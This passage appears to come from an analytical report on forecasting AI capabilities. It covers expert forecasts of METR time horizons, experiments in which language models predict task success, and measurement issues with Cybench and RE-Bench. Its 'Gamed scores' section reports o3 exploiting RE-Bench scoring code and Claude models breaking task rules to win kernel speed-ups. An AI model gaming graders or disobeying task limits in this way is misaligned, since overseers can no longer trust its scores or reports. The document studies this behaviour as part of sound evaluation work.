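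#### The LEAP panel's forecasts

The LEAP expert panel described earlier offers a direct test of how well people forecast horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would record by the end of the year. The longest horizon recorded when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

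On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, the increase to that level was nearly nine-tenths of the growth that the median expert expected over more than eight months. A horizon another 18 minutes longer would pass the median expert's forecast.

The forecasts imply a slower pace than the recent trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.18 doublings, and the survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year, so the implied doubling time is

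8.4 / 1.18 = 7.1 months

This is close to the average since 2019. A doubling time of 4.2 months would have given two doublings, or 6 hours. The panel's members may not have calculated this, but their median matches a forecast that extends the long-run trend and ignores the faster progress since 2024. Cotra attributed her own low forecast to relying on the long-run trend in this way.

The panel's forecasts for eight-hour tasks look even more cautious. If progress continued at the pace implied by the experts' median forecast for 2026, AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success around September 2027, but the experts' median forecast for that milestone was 2030. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to a steady trend, and the public's was 2037. The experts as a group seem to have expected progress to slow after 2026, although the medians for the two questions may come from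 different people, so individual experts weren't necessarily inconsistent. The Forecasting Research Institute did not use Mythos Preview's result as the baseline for these forecasts, and a new survey might produce earlier dates.

### Research work inside AI companies

Task length is a less useful guide to AI performance in research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to do. METR examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment in early 2026. It found that when progress was easy to verify, as in optimising a program or searching for vulnerabilities, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of how an adversary would respond.

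Agents do well on MirrorCode, a test METR built with Epoch AI in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. METR reports that current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. Solutions to Cybench and most RE-Bench tasks are also easy to check, so a forecaster can learn little from either benchmark about a model's ability to choose a worthwhile research question.

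OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on the research their models do in practice. These figures have an advantage over benchmarks because they cover real work, but each company measures its own models by its own definitions, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. Neither series measures time horizons.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, a September 2026 post, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of its models' performance on real research tasks as roughly flat from January to July. OpenAI gave a more favourable account the same month in *Research acceleration*, reporting that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

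Both accounts could be correct, because OpenAI describes a level of ability and Naam describes a trend. The trend could also look flat despite progress if staff gave the models harder tasks as they improved. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed. The level OpenAI describes needs some qualification, because people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to a September Help Net Security article on OpenAI's announcement.

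In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The work remains under human supervision. This share can grow because the models become more capable, staff become more willing to delegate, or the mix of work changes, so a forecaster extending the trend would have to predict all three. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so a change in how they rate could change the estimate even if the work stayed the same.

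## Experiments in which language models forecast success on tasks

Language models can make hundreds of forecasts about results that researchers already have, while a yearly survey question gives only one outcome to check. In recent experiments, most models estimated other AI agents' success rates on security benchmarks to within about 4 to 6 percentage points, but models overestimated their own scores on engineering tasks by an average of 21 percentage points. The models in the security experiment had far more useful information, so the difference is only weak evidence that security results are easier to predict.

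### Estimating other agents' scores on security benchmarks

The Delphi method collects expert judgement in rounds. Experts give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts with language models, each prompted to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

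Lorenz and Fritz tested the models' estimates on three benchmarks with published results. Besides Cybench, they used BountyBench, in which agents detect, exploit and patch flaws in 25 real systems, and CyberGym, in which agents write exploits for 1,507 vulnerabilities in open-source software. For each forecast, they hid one agent's score and gave the model the names, descriptions and scores of the other agents. On Cybench, the model estimated one agent's success rate from those of 19 others. On BountyBench, it estimated one agent's success at one of the three kinds of task. Five copies of the model, each in a different role, gave one answer each, and Lorenz and Fritz averaged the answers. The test had no rounds of feedback, so it measures the models' judgement and not the full Delphi procedure.

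The table shows the mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and result) in percentage points. The last column shows the error from predicting that each agent will match the average of the other agents. For BountyBench, that average covers only tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Three open-weight models | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 to 7.3 | 12.3 |
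| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 to 10.8 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 16.7 |

The simple average is easy to beat because it doesn't account for which agent is missing. Removing a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, so the forecast is lowest for the best agents. This probably explains why the correlation between forecasts and results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark. Most of the models' accuracy came from information about which agent they were judging.

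They also had access to later results. When the hidden agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the list still included its predecessor Sonnet 4.5, at 60%, and its successor Opus 4.6, at 93%. A guess halfway between these scores, 76.5%, would have missed the listed score of 82% by only 5.5 points. Respondents to the 2025 survey had no successor's score to consult, and the highest score known at the time was 35%. The experiment shows that Cybench scores can be estimated from similar agents' results, but not that anyone could have foreseen how quickly the scores would rise. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed all the others, which is the situation most like forecasting a future record.

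#### Calibration and memory

The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that agents with a predicted score of around 40% scored around 40% on average. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the forecasts into ten bands and compared the average forecast in each band with the average result. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. On Cybench and BountyBench, where each score is based on 40 tasks, chance alone could produce gaps of that size. CyberGym has many more tasks, which makes the test stricter, and all five models had a small but detectable calibration error on it.

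The models judged their own uncertainty less well. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz did not ask for ranges with a fixed probability of containing the score, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the survey's 80% intervals.

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 might have seen some Cybench results in training, since the benchmark came out before their training data ended. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked both models to recall each agent's score without showing them any other agents' scores. The average error rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. For agents whose results appeared after each model's training data ended, the errors were 5.3 points across 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 across eight for Opus 4.1. These were slightly higher than in the original forecasts, but the differences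 could be due to chance. Memorised results therefore cannot explain most of the accuracy, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest contribution.

#### Comparison with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human experts, but on questions with no known answers. In one study, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, security experts saw a Cybench task and assumed that it was the hardest an AI model could solve. They then estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop malware successfully with that model's help. The estimates of the study's two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from one panel's, and Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points from the same panel's. GPT-5.1's must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the other panel's.

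The models and human experts agreed less when they had to estimate open-ended numbers. In a study of ransomware, the median human estimate for the number of attackers with access to the most capable model was 30, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. Both models also estimated a much lower average ransom than the humans did, because most of their answers included victims who paid nothing. Clearer wording removed most of that difference. On a third subject, sea-level rise, the models' median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about half the human experts'.

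None of these studies asked people to estimate the benchmark scores that the models estimated, so the results do not show that language models forecast Cybench better than people do. The survey can't provide that comparison either, because its respondents answered a harder question with less information.

### Predicting the score of a finished engineering run

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict the results of their own work. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. Agents get 4 to 18 hours per task. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable. Scores cannot go above 100, unlike those on RE-Bench.

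An agent can test its work on development cases, which are the examples, data or workloads supplied with the task, but its final score comes from hidden cases that it never sees. In one task, the agent writes software that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional models of machine parts. The best attempt by Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example parts perfectly. On two hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 14 and 0 out of 100 because it missed details that were not in the examples. Across the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both sets of cases, agents scored 18 points higher on the development cases than on the hidden ones.

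After each run, the same model received the task instructions and the log of the run and forecast both scores. The prompt explained the difference between the two sets of cases and asked for the main risk. All 14 models overestimated the hidden score on average, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). Their 80% intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs, and in 44% the score was below the interval.

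The models forecast a drop of only 5.5 points between the development and hidden cases, but the actual drop was 18. That error accounts for about 12 of the 21 points by which their forecasts were too high, and the other 9 or so came from overestimating the development scores. In about half of the runs, the agent had noted that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest.

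Forecasts were worst where hidden cases differed greatly from development cases. Two tasks required a method to work on unfamiliar machines or in new geographical regions. The models predicted hidden scores of about 75 and 82 on these tasks, but the actual scores were between 24 and 33.

The choice of tasks may also have made the models look more overconfident. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, so a model that judged its work against ordinary engineering problems would expect too high a score. The models were better at comparing runs. Choosing the one of eight runs with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement over a random choice that always choosing the best run would have achieved.

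OWE-Bench has six machine-learning tasks and none in security. Cole and colleagues do not break down the forecast errors by field, but they report the difference between development and hidden scores for five of the machine-learning tasks. The difference averages 15 points, almost all of it from one task, detecting faults in unfamiliar machines. The average for the other four is about 2 points. The difference here seems to depend more on whether the hidden cases resemble the visible ones than on whether the task belongs to machine learning.

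### Self-forecasts on software and machine-learning tasks

Models are also overconfident about ordinary programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had each of three models review patches written by agents using that same model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes.

| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
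|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Opus 4.5, however, was too pessimistic when it judged runs that were three-quarters complete, giving them a 17% chance of success on average. Seeing the finished patch did not clearly help any of the models distinguish successes from failures. Their forecasts before the work began were at least as informative, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Asking a model to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points.

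Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence when models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Most models were still somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Barkan and colleagues point out that this ability matters in a cyberattack, where a failed step can expose the attacker, but they tested it on ordinary programming.

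Forecasts about machine-learning experiments look less one-sided. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models 269 proposed changes to code for past data-science competitions and asked what score each change would produce. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted for 82% of the changes whether the score would improve. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Three of the models had written the proposals, and their forecasts were no more optimistic for their own proposals than for each other's.

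Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects, since Opus 5.5 predicted a change of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was 2. But any forecaster with incomplete information looks too cautious when one starts from the largest outcomes, because part of each was unforeseeable. A fairer check starts from the forecast and asks what followed. The published figures allow this, because the slope of results against forecasts is R² divided by the slope of forecasts against results:

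0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted an effect of one standard deviation, the actual effect averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other models, the average was between 0.62 and 0.72. By this measure, the models exaggerated the effects of the changes, whether good or bad.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. On the smooth curves that show a model's loss falling, the best language model's errors were about 66% smaller than those of a forecast of no change, and a standard curve-fitting method's errors were 62% smaller. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, the reductions were 43% for the language model and 13% for curve fitting. None of the methods could reliably identify runs that would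 fail.

The same study tested whether a language model could forecast the progress of AI agents doing research. A model that read several runs of each task together could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come. For a single run, its forecast was no more accurate than assuming the latest score would not change. Research progress can therefore appear more predictable when a forecast covers many runs than when it covers one.

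### What a clean comparison of security and research would need

The Scalable Delphi and OWE-Bench experiments differ in much more than subject:

| | Scalable Delphi | OWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Agent being judged | Another agent | The forecasting model's own agent |
| Quantity forecast | Success rate over many tasks | Score on one run |
| Information | Other agents' scores and descriptions | Instructions and the log of the run |
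| Forecast | Average of five answers | One answer |
| Reported error | Average size of the miss | Average overestimate |

A single run is harder to predict than an average over many tasks, but bad luck in individual runs would not make forecasts too high on average across thousands of them. The choice of error measure doesn't explain the gap either. The average error, ignoring direction, is at least as large as the average overestimate, so it was at least 21 points on OWE-Bench.

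The information given to the models probably matters most. Scalable Delphi's models could compare an agent with others whose scores they knew, while OWE-Bench's models had no such scores to refer to. When GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were asked to recall Cybench scores without seeing other agents' results, they missed by 13 to 19 points, nearly as much as the average overestimate on OWE-Bench. Because the prompt asked them to recall the scores rather than work them out, this result is only a rough guide to how much the reference scores helped.

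A clean comparison would have the same models forecast the same agents' results on both security and machine-learning research tasks. The forecasting models would need equivalent information for both kinds of task, such as the task description and earlier agents' scores, and would have to make their forecasts before the agents began. Once an agent has captured a flag, its log usually contains strong evidence of success, so forecasts made afterwards would make security results seem easier to predict.

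The tasks in both fields should take people about the same time and produce similar average scores, because a low score leaves more room for overestimation. Each forecast should cover the same number of runs, and researchers should compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as repeating the latest agent's score. To test the kind of forecast collected in the survey, they would have to withhold every result after a fixed date, including those of later models. They would also need several benchmarks in each field, because with only one per field, a difference in scoring rules could be mistaken for a difference between cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

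## Differences in how the scores were measured and reported

Assuming a maximum RE-Bench score of 1.82, the survey's median forecast was too low by 1.03 in log-odds on Cybench and by 0.07 on RE-Bench. Some of this 0.96 difference may be unrelated to AI systems' abilities. The organisers gave respondents an outdated Cybench score, many respondents expected companies to hide good security results, and testers ran the two benchmarks under different conditions. The outdated score could explain about 9 of the 20 percentage points by which the forecast was too low on Cybench. However, Anthropic measured the final Cybench result more strictly than the survey's rules required, and adjusting for that brings the error back to most or all of its original size.

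### The outdated Cybench baseline

Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not know that the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a government testing body, had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published that figure in a joint December report on their pre-release tests of o1, so the survey's earliest respondents could not have seen it.

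Given ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 18 of the 40 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14. o1 solved every task that any of the four comparison models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did. One of the three had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, and o1 solved it every time.

Correcting the baseline makes no difference to the miss if the forecast stays at 62%. But respondents who knew about the 45% might have forecast more. Suppose they started from the stated baseline and added the progress they expected, which was 1.11 in log-odds. Starting from 45% instead gives

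ln(0.45 / 0.55) + 1.11 = −0.20 + 1.11 = 0.91

This corresponds to a score of 71%, which is 11 points below the result instead of 20. The answer depends on how respondents used the baseline:

| Use of the baseline | Forecast starting from 45% | Missing points explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 62% | 0 |
| Close the same share of the distance to 100% | 68% | 6 |
| Add the same gain in log-odds | 71% | 9 |
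| Add the same number of points | 72% | 10 |
| Multiply by the same factor | 80% | 18 |

Multiplying is the least sensible method because it would turn a 60% baseline into a forecast above 100%. The middle three are fairly close to each other.

The FrontierMath forecasts suggest that respondents paid attention to baselines. When o3's score raised the baseline by 2.7 in log-odds, the median forecast rose by 2.1. If Cybench respondents had reacted as strongly, their median would have been about 69%. But o3 also gave people a reason to expect faster progress, so the baseline alone probably had a smaller effect. Epoch AI also found that some Cybench respondents argued from the difficulty of the tasks, not from past scores. For both reasons, nine points is a generous estimate.

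The 45% baseline may have been too low. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but thought a version better suited to tools might score higher. o1 was also still solving new tasks as it approached the limit of 100 messages per attempt, while the other models' scores had levelled off. One more solved task would have raised the baseline to 47.5% and the adjusted forecast to 73%.

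### Expected secrecy about security results

How far expected secrecy lowered the Cybench forecasts depends on how respondents turned their beliefs into a number. As a made-up example, take a respondent who expects models to reach 80% but sees a 40% chance that companies will publish nothing above 50%. Averaging the two outcomes gives

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%

This person's forecast is 12 points lower than the ability they expect. Someone with the same beliefs who reported the more likely outcome would still have answered 80%, so even if many forecasters expected secrecy, that may not have lowered the median much.

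The survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings offer a rough check on whether respondents expected companies to hide dangerous abilities. A company that wanted to hide them would also have a reason to keep its ratings low, yet the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating to at least "medium". Respondents seem to have had some doubts about disclosure but not to have expected companies to withhold results in general. However, a "medium" rating may be less embarrassing than a very high benchmark score.

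Anthropic did publicise its scores. In a post about AI for cyber defence, it reported that its models' success rate on Cybench with ten attempts had doubled in six months, from 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that presents security skills as help for defenders has a reason to advertise a high score.

Anthropic's safety policy also gave it little reason to hide a high security score. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the policy set no threshold for security skills, so a high Cybench score did not oblige the company to add safeguards. The policy did set thresholds for AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have to meet a higher security standard and explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On paper, the company therefore had more reason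 to hide a high research score, but it published both kinds. It also reported that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores at which its automated tests could no longer rule out this ability.

Respondents who expected less from other companies were partly right. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system scored 70% on the company's own capture-the-flag tasks, but this result did not count towards the survey question. Outsiders can produce missing Cybench scores themselves, as US AISI did for o1, because Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark's tasks and code to the public.

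Published RE-Bench results were scarcer. METR tested OpenAI's o4-mini on five of the seven problems in 2025 and found that it beat the median human expert when given 32 hours in total. A trader's comment on Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at around 0.7. The final result probably comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), since machine-learning research is one of the four main risk areas in Google's safety framework. That suggests two organisations, METR and Google, published RE-Bench results during the year. Anthropic instead used two sets of in-house tasks to assess AI research in its system card for Opus 4.5.

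Companies also differ in how much detail they report. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic published a 150-page account of its tests, while Google gave only a brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro that left out many results. He adds that Anthropic also withheld several results.

### The results that decided the two questions

Anthropic reported Opus 4.5's Cybench score of 82% as an average over single attempts. People often describe this result as 32 solved tasks out of 39, which is about 82%, as Ajeya Cotra does in her review of her forecasts. But the average could mean either that the model always solved the same 32 tasks, or that it solved some tasks every time and others only occasionally. In the second case, it would have solved more than 32 at least once.

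Both survey questions asked for the best published score, which tends to be higher when more models are tested. Suppose the leading models' true RE-Bench scores have a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. One model picked at random would score 1.10 on average, while the best of three would average about 1.18. Anthropic alone reported Cybench results for at least four of its 2025 models, so the best published Cybench score was more likely than the best published RE-Bench score to come from the best model available.

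Models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were not tested on RE-Bench. If one of them could have beaten Gemini 3 Pro, the median forecast of 1.1 was less accurate than it looks, and the table shows by how much.

| Best RE-Bench score | Forecast minus result | Miss as a share of the 1.82 ceiling | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (actual result) | −0.03 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 1.20 | −0.10 | 5% | 0.24 |
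| 1.27 | −0.17 | 9% | 0.41 |
| 1.40 | −0.30 | 16% | 0.78 |

Cybench gives some idea of how much a missing model can matter. Without Opus 4.5, the result would have been Sonnet 4.5's 76.5%, which is 0.34 lower in log-odds. If leaving out the best model lowered the RE-Bench result by the same amount, that model would have scored about 1.27. The median forecast would then look clearly too low, and the more optimistic forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland would look better.

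In Anthropic's in-house tests, Opus 4.5 did well on similar problems. It made the training of a small language model 16.5 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's reference solution. It also made a kernel 252 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of human work. On the hard version of a forecasting problem, though, its error was larger than the human expert's (5.71 compared with 5.3). These results make a RE-Bench score above 1.13 plausible, but they cannot be converted to the benchmark's normalized scale.

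The two missing RE-Bench problems add uncertainty in both directions. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged a on those two, its score on all seven would have been

(5 × 1.13 + 2a) / 7

If the average score on the two missing problems were 0.5, the full score would be 0.95, and the median forecast would have been 0.15 too high. If the average were 1.5, the full score would be 1.24, and the forecast would have been 0.14 too low. The average maximum score for five problems also ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing, because Epoch AI's maximum differs between problems. Cybench's one missing task has much less effect.

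### Attempts and budgets

The baselines and the final results came from different kinds of test:

| | Cybench baseline | Cybench result | RE-Bench baseline | RE-Bench result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | US AISI | Anthropic | METR | Probably Google |
| Tasks | 40 | 39 | 7 | 5 |
| Attempts | Best of 10 | Average of single attempts | Best of 128, half an hour each | Not given by Epoch AI |
| Score | 35% | 82% | 0.61 | 1.13 |

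On Cybench, the change from the best of ten attempts to single attempts made progress look smaller than it was. The difference between the two measures varies by model:

| Model | Single attempts | Best of ten | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% | 35.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 27.5% | 0.36 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| o1 | 34.5% | 45.0% | 0.44 |
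| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 76.5% | 0.77 |

US AISI measured the first four models, and Anthropic measured the last. If ten attempts raised Opus 4.5's score by a similar amount, its best-of-ten score would have been 85% to 91%. The survey's rules allowed ten attempts, so under those rules the median forecast was probably 23 to 29 points too low.

This also weakens the argument that an outdated baseline explains the miss. With ten attempts throughout, the baseline is 45%, the adjusted forecast is 71% and the result is between 85% and 91%, which leaves a miss of 14 to 20 points. With single attempts throughout, the best baseline is o1's 34.5%, almost exactly the 35% that respondents saw, so the full 20-point miss remains. The 35% was outdated as a best-of-ten score, but the question was decided on single-attempt scores, for which it was about right.

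Anthropic's own series of scores supports the same conclusion. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, the best-of-ten score rose by 1.76 in log-odds, more than the 1.11 that respondents expected for the whole year. Anthropic tested both models with the same number of attempts, although it may have improved its tools in between.

The length of each attempt can matter even more than the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues limited their agents to 15 turns and kept only the last three exchanges in memory, and o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks. US AISI allowed 100 messages, fixed faults in some tasks and adjusted its prompts after reading trial runs, and the same model averaged 25.8% on single attempts. That is a rise of 1.14 in log-odds, slightly more than the progress respondents expected in a year.

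If Anthropic allowed longer attempts than US AISI did, that could similarly explain some of the gain between their tests. Anthropic mentions one network-traffic task that took Claude 38 minutes. UK AISI has since found that raising the compute limit changes both how capable the best models look and how fast they appear to improve.

On RE-Bench, testers can choose between many short attempts and fewer long ones. With 16 two-hour attempts, o1-preview scored 0.60, almost level with the 2024 baseline, at less than half the cost. Among human experts, the best of eight runs of eight hours each averaged 1.27. That is 1.40 in log-odds above the median run, a larger gap than the rise in the best AI score during 2025. Part of the gap reflects differences in skill between people, but it shows how much a best-of-several score can exceed a typical one.

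If Gemini 3 Pro reached 1.13 with far fewer attempts than the 128 behind the baseline, the published scores understate how much AI systems improved on RE-Bench. If it used a larger budget than the baseline, which the survey's cost rule allowed, the scores overstate the improvement. Binksmith and colleagues put the cost of the human score of 1.27 at $10,000, nearly eight times the cost of the 2024 baseline. A skilled engineer working alone might reach that score for less, which would lower the spending limit.

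### Gamed scores

An agent on RE-Bench can sometimes raise its score by exploiting the scoring code instead of solving the problem. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in a substantial minority of its RE-Bench runs, much more often than on METR's other software tasks. When METR detected such runs, it counted them as failures.

Taking the best of many attempts makes detection more important. If an agent games the score in only 1% of its runs, the chance that at least one of 128 runs is affected is

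1 − 0.99^128 = 72%

A run in which the agent faked success is likely to have the highest score, so a tester who keeps the best result without reading the log will often keep a faked one. Faking success is harder on Cybench because the agent has to submit a secret string.

In Anthropic's own research tasks, the software repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more to succeed. On two versions of the kernel task, this often led the model to break the rules about which changes it could make. The grader did not reject the forbidden speed-ups, so the scores partly measured the model's willingness to disobey instructions. Anthropic stopped using both versions.

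If gamed runs inflated the RE-Bench score of 1.13, the median forecast for that benchmark was too high, and the gap between the two benchmarks is larger than it appears. Gaming therefore cannot help explain why the Cybench forecast was less accurate than the RE-Bench forecast.

### Published competition solutions

The organisers of all four Cybench competitions released their challenges with detailed write-ups, and Zhang and colleagues added a solution script for every task. A model trained on this material could repeat the steps without having the skill to find them. This risk was small for most models in 2024. The training data of every tested model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended in December 2023. Nearly half of the tasks came out after that, and almost all of those models' successes were on these newer tasks. By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, every task was more than a year old.

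Zhang and colleagues describe a similar benchmark based on a university-level competition. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended. Such a sharp drop would be expected if the model had memorised solutions, though the later tasks may also have been harder.

Web access made little difference in the original Cybench tests. With three attempts per task, web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 15%. A stronger agent might have made better use of any write-ups it found.

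Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole forecasting error. The forecast of 62% left about 15 tasks unsolved, and Opus 4.5 would have had to solve eight of them from memory alone to account for the gap. Most of the same material was available when Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, which came out two months earlier and averaged only 60%. AI Digest could have adjusted the score for contamination but left it at 82%. Memorisation may still have added a few points, and testing the model on newly written tasks of the same difficulty would be the best way to measure this.

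### How much each explanation can carry

The table ranks the explanations by how much each could narrow the 0.96 log-odds gap between the Cybench and RE-Bench misses. A negative number means that correcting for the problem would widen the gap.

| Explanation | Possible reduction in the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated Cybench baseline | 0 to 0.42 | Assumes respondents added a fixed gain to the stated score |
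| Stronger model untested on RE-Bench | About 0.34 | Borrowed from the effect of omitting Opus 4.5 on Cybench |
| Two missing RE-Bench problems | −0.41 to 0.26 | Assumes an average of 0.5 to 1.5 on those two |
| Expected secrecy about Cybench | Unknown, possibly large | Written reasons from a few dozen respondents |
| Published Cybench solutions | Unknown, probably small | Opus 4.5 scored far higher than Sonnet 4.5 with similar material available |
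| Gamed RE-Bench runs | Zero or negative | Any inflation makes the RE-Bench result too high |
| Single attempts on Cybench | −0.77 to −0.24 | Gains that other models made from ten attempts |

The effect of expected secrecy is the hardest to estimate because the survey did not have respondents separate what models could do from what companies would publish. For expected secrecy to explain the 11 points that remain after the baseline correction, the median respondent would have had to forecast 71% while privately expecting models to reach 82%, which is plausible.

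The outdated baseline and an untested model could together remove up to 0.76 of the gap. Allowing for the stricter measurement of the Cybench result adds back between 0.24 and 0.77. On these figures, the differences in measurement explain between none and a little over half of the gap. The rest must come from expected secrecy, the missing RE-Bench problems or a real difference in how fast the two abilities grew.

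## Differences in how fast the abilities grew

During 2025, the best Cybench score rose 1.65 to 2 times as much in log-odds as the best RE-Bench score. AI companies can train models on security tasks cheaply and in large numbers, which may be one reason. But software tasks are just as easy to train on, and forecasters overestimated progress on them. Another possible reason is that AI systems improved generally, and that general improvement raises Cybench scores more than RE-Bench scores.

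### Training on tasks that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices it made in successful attempts more likely. If a program can check whether each attempt succeeded, a company can train a model this way on thousands of tasks without human graders.

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, describes such a training run in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The model makes 16 attempts at each task. In the simplest case, an attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The learning signal for attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

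A_i = R_i − R̄

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a signal of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing, so Xiaomi drops those groups. The method therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Each update to Xiaomi's model uses about 25,000 attempts at 1,568 tasks. For its security tasks, Xiaomi says the check on each attempt must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". The model receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to write an input that triggers it. A simple text comparison then shows whether the program crashed in the right way and in the right place. OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed vulnerabilities.

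*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses a similar check to train an agent to take over a Linux machine. The check is whether the agent gains administrator access, which the paper calls the cleanest reward for this purpose. Capturing a flag also has a yes-or-no result.

A machine-learning experiment returns a number that can change when someone reruns the same code with a different random seed. Suppose that identical runs vary with a standard deviation of s, and that a new version of the code is better by d. For the measured difference to be about twice its standard error, a tester needs

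n = 8 × (s / d)²

runs of each version. If s is 0.10 and d is 0.05, that means 32 runs of each. The runs also take time. At half an hour per attempt, as in METR's 2024 baseline for RE-Bench, the attempts behind a single one of Xiaomi's updates would take more than 12,500 hours of machine time.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran into both problems. Their system rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a rewrite if the agent scores higher on a set of engineering tasks. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and kept seven. Srikanth and colleagues could not firmly establish whether an improved agent was better than a human-designed one at finding further improvements, because the scores were noisy and extra runs were expensive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly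 finds that training on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify.

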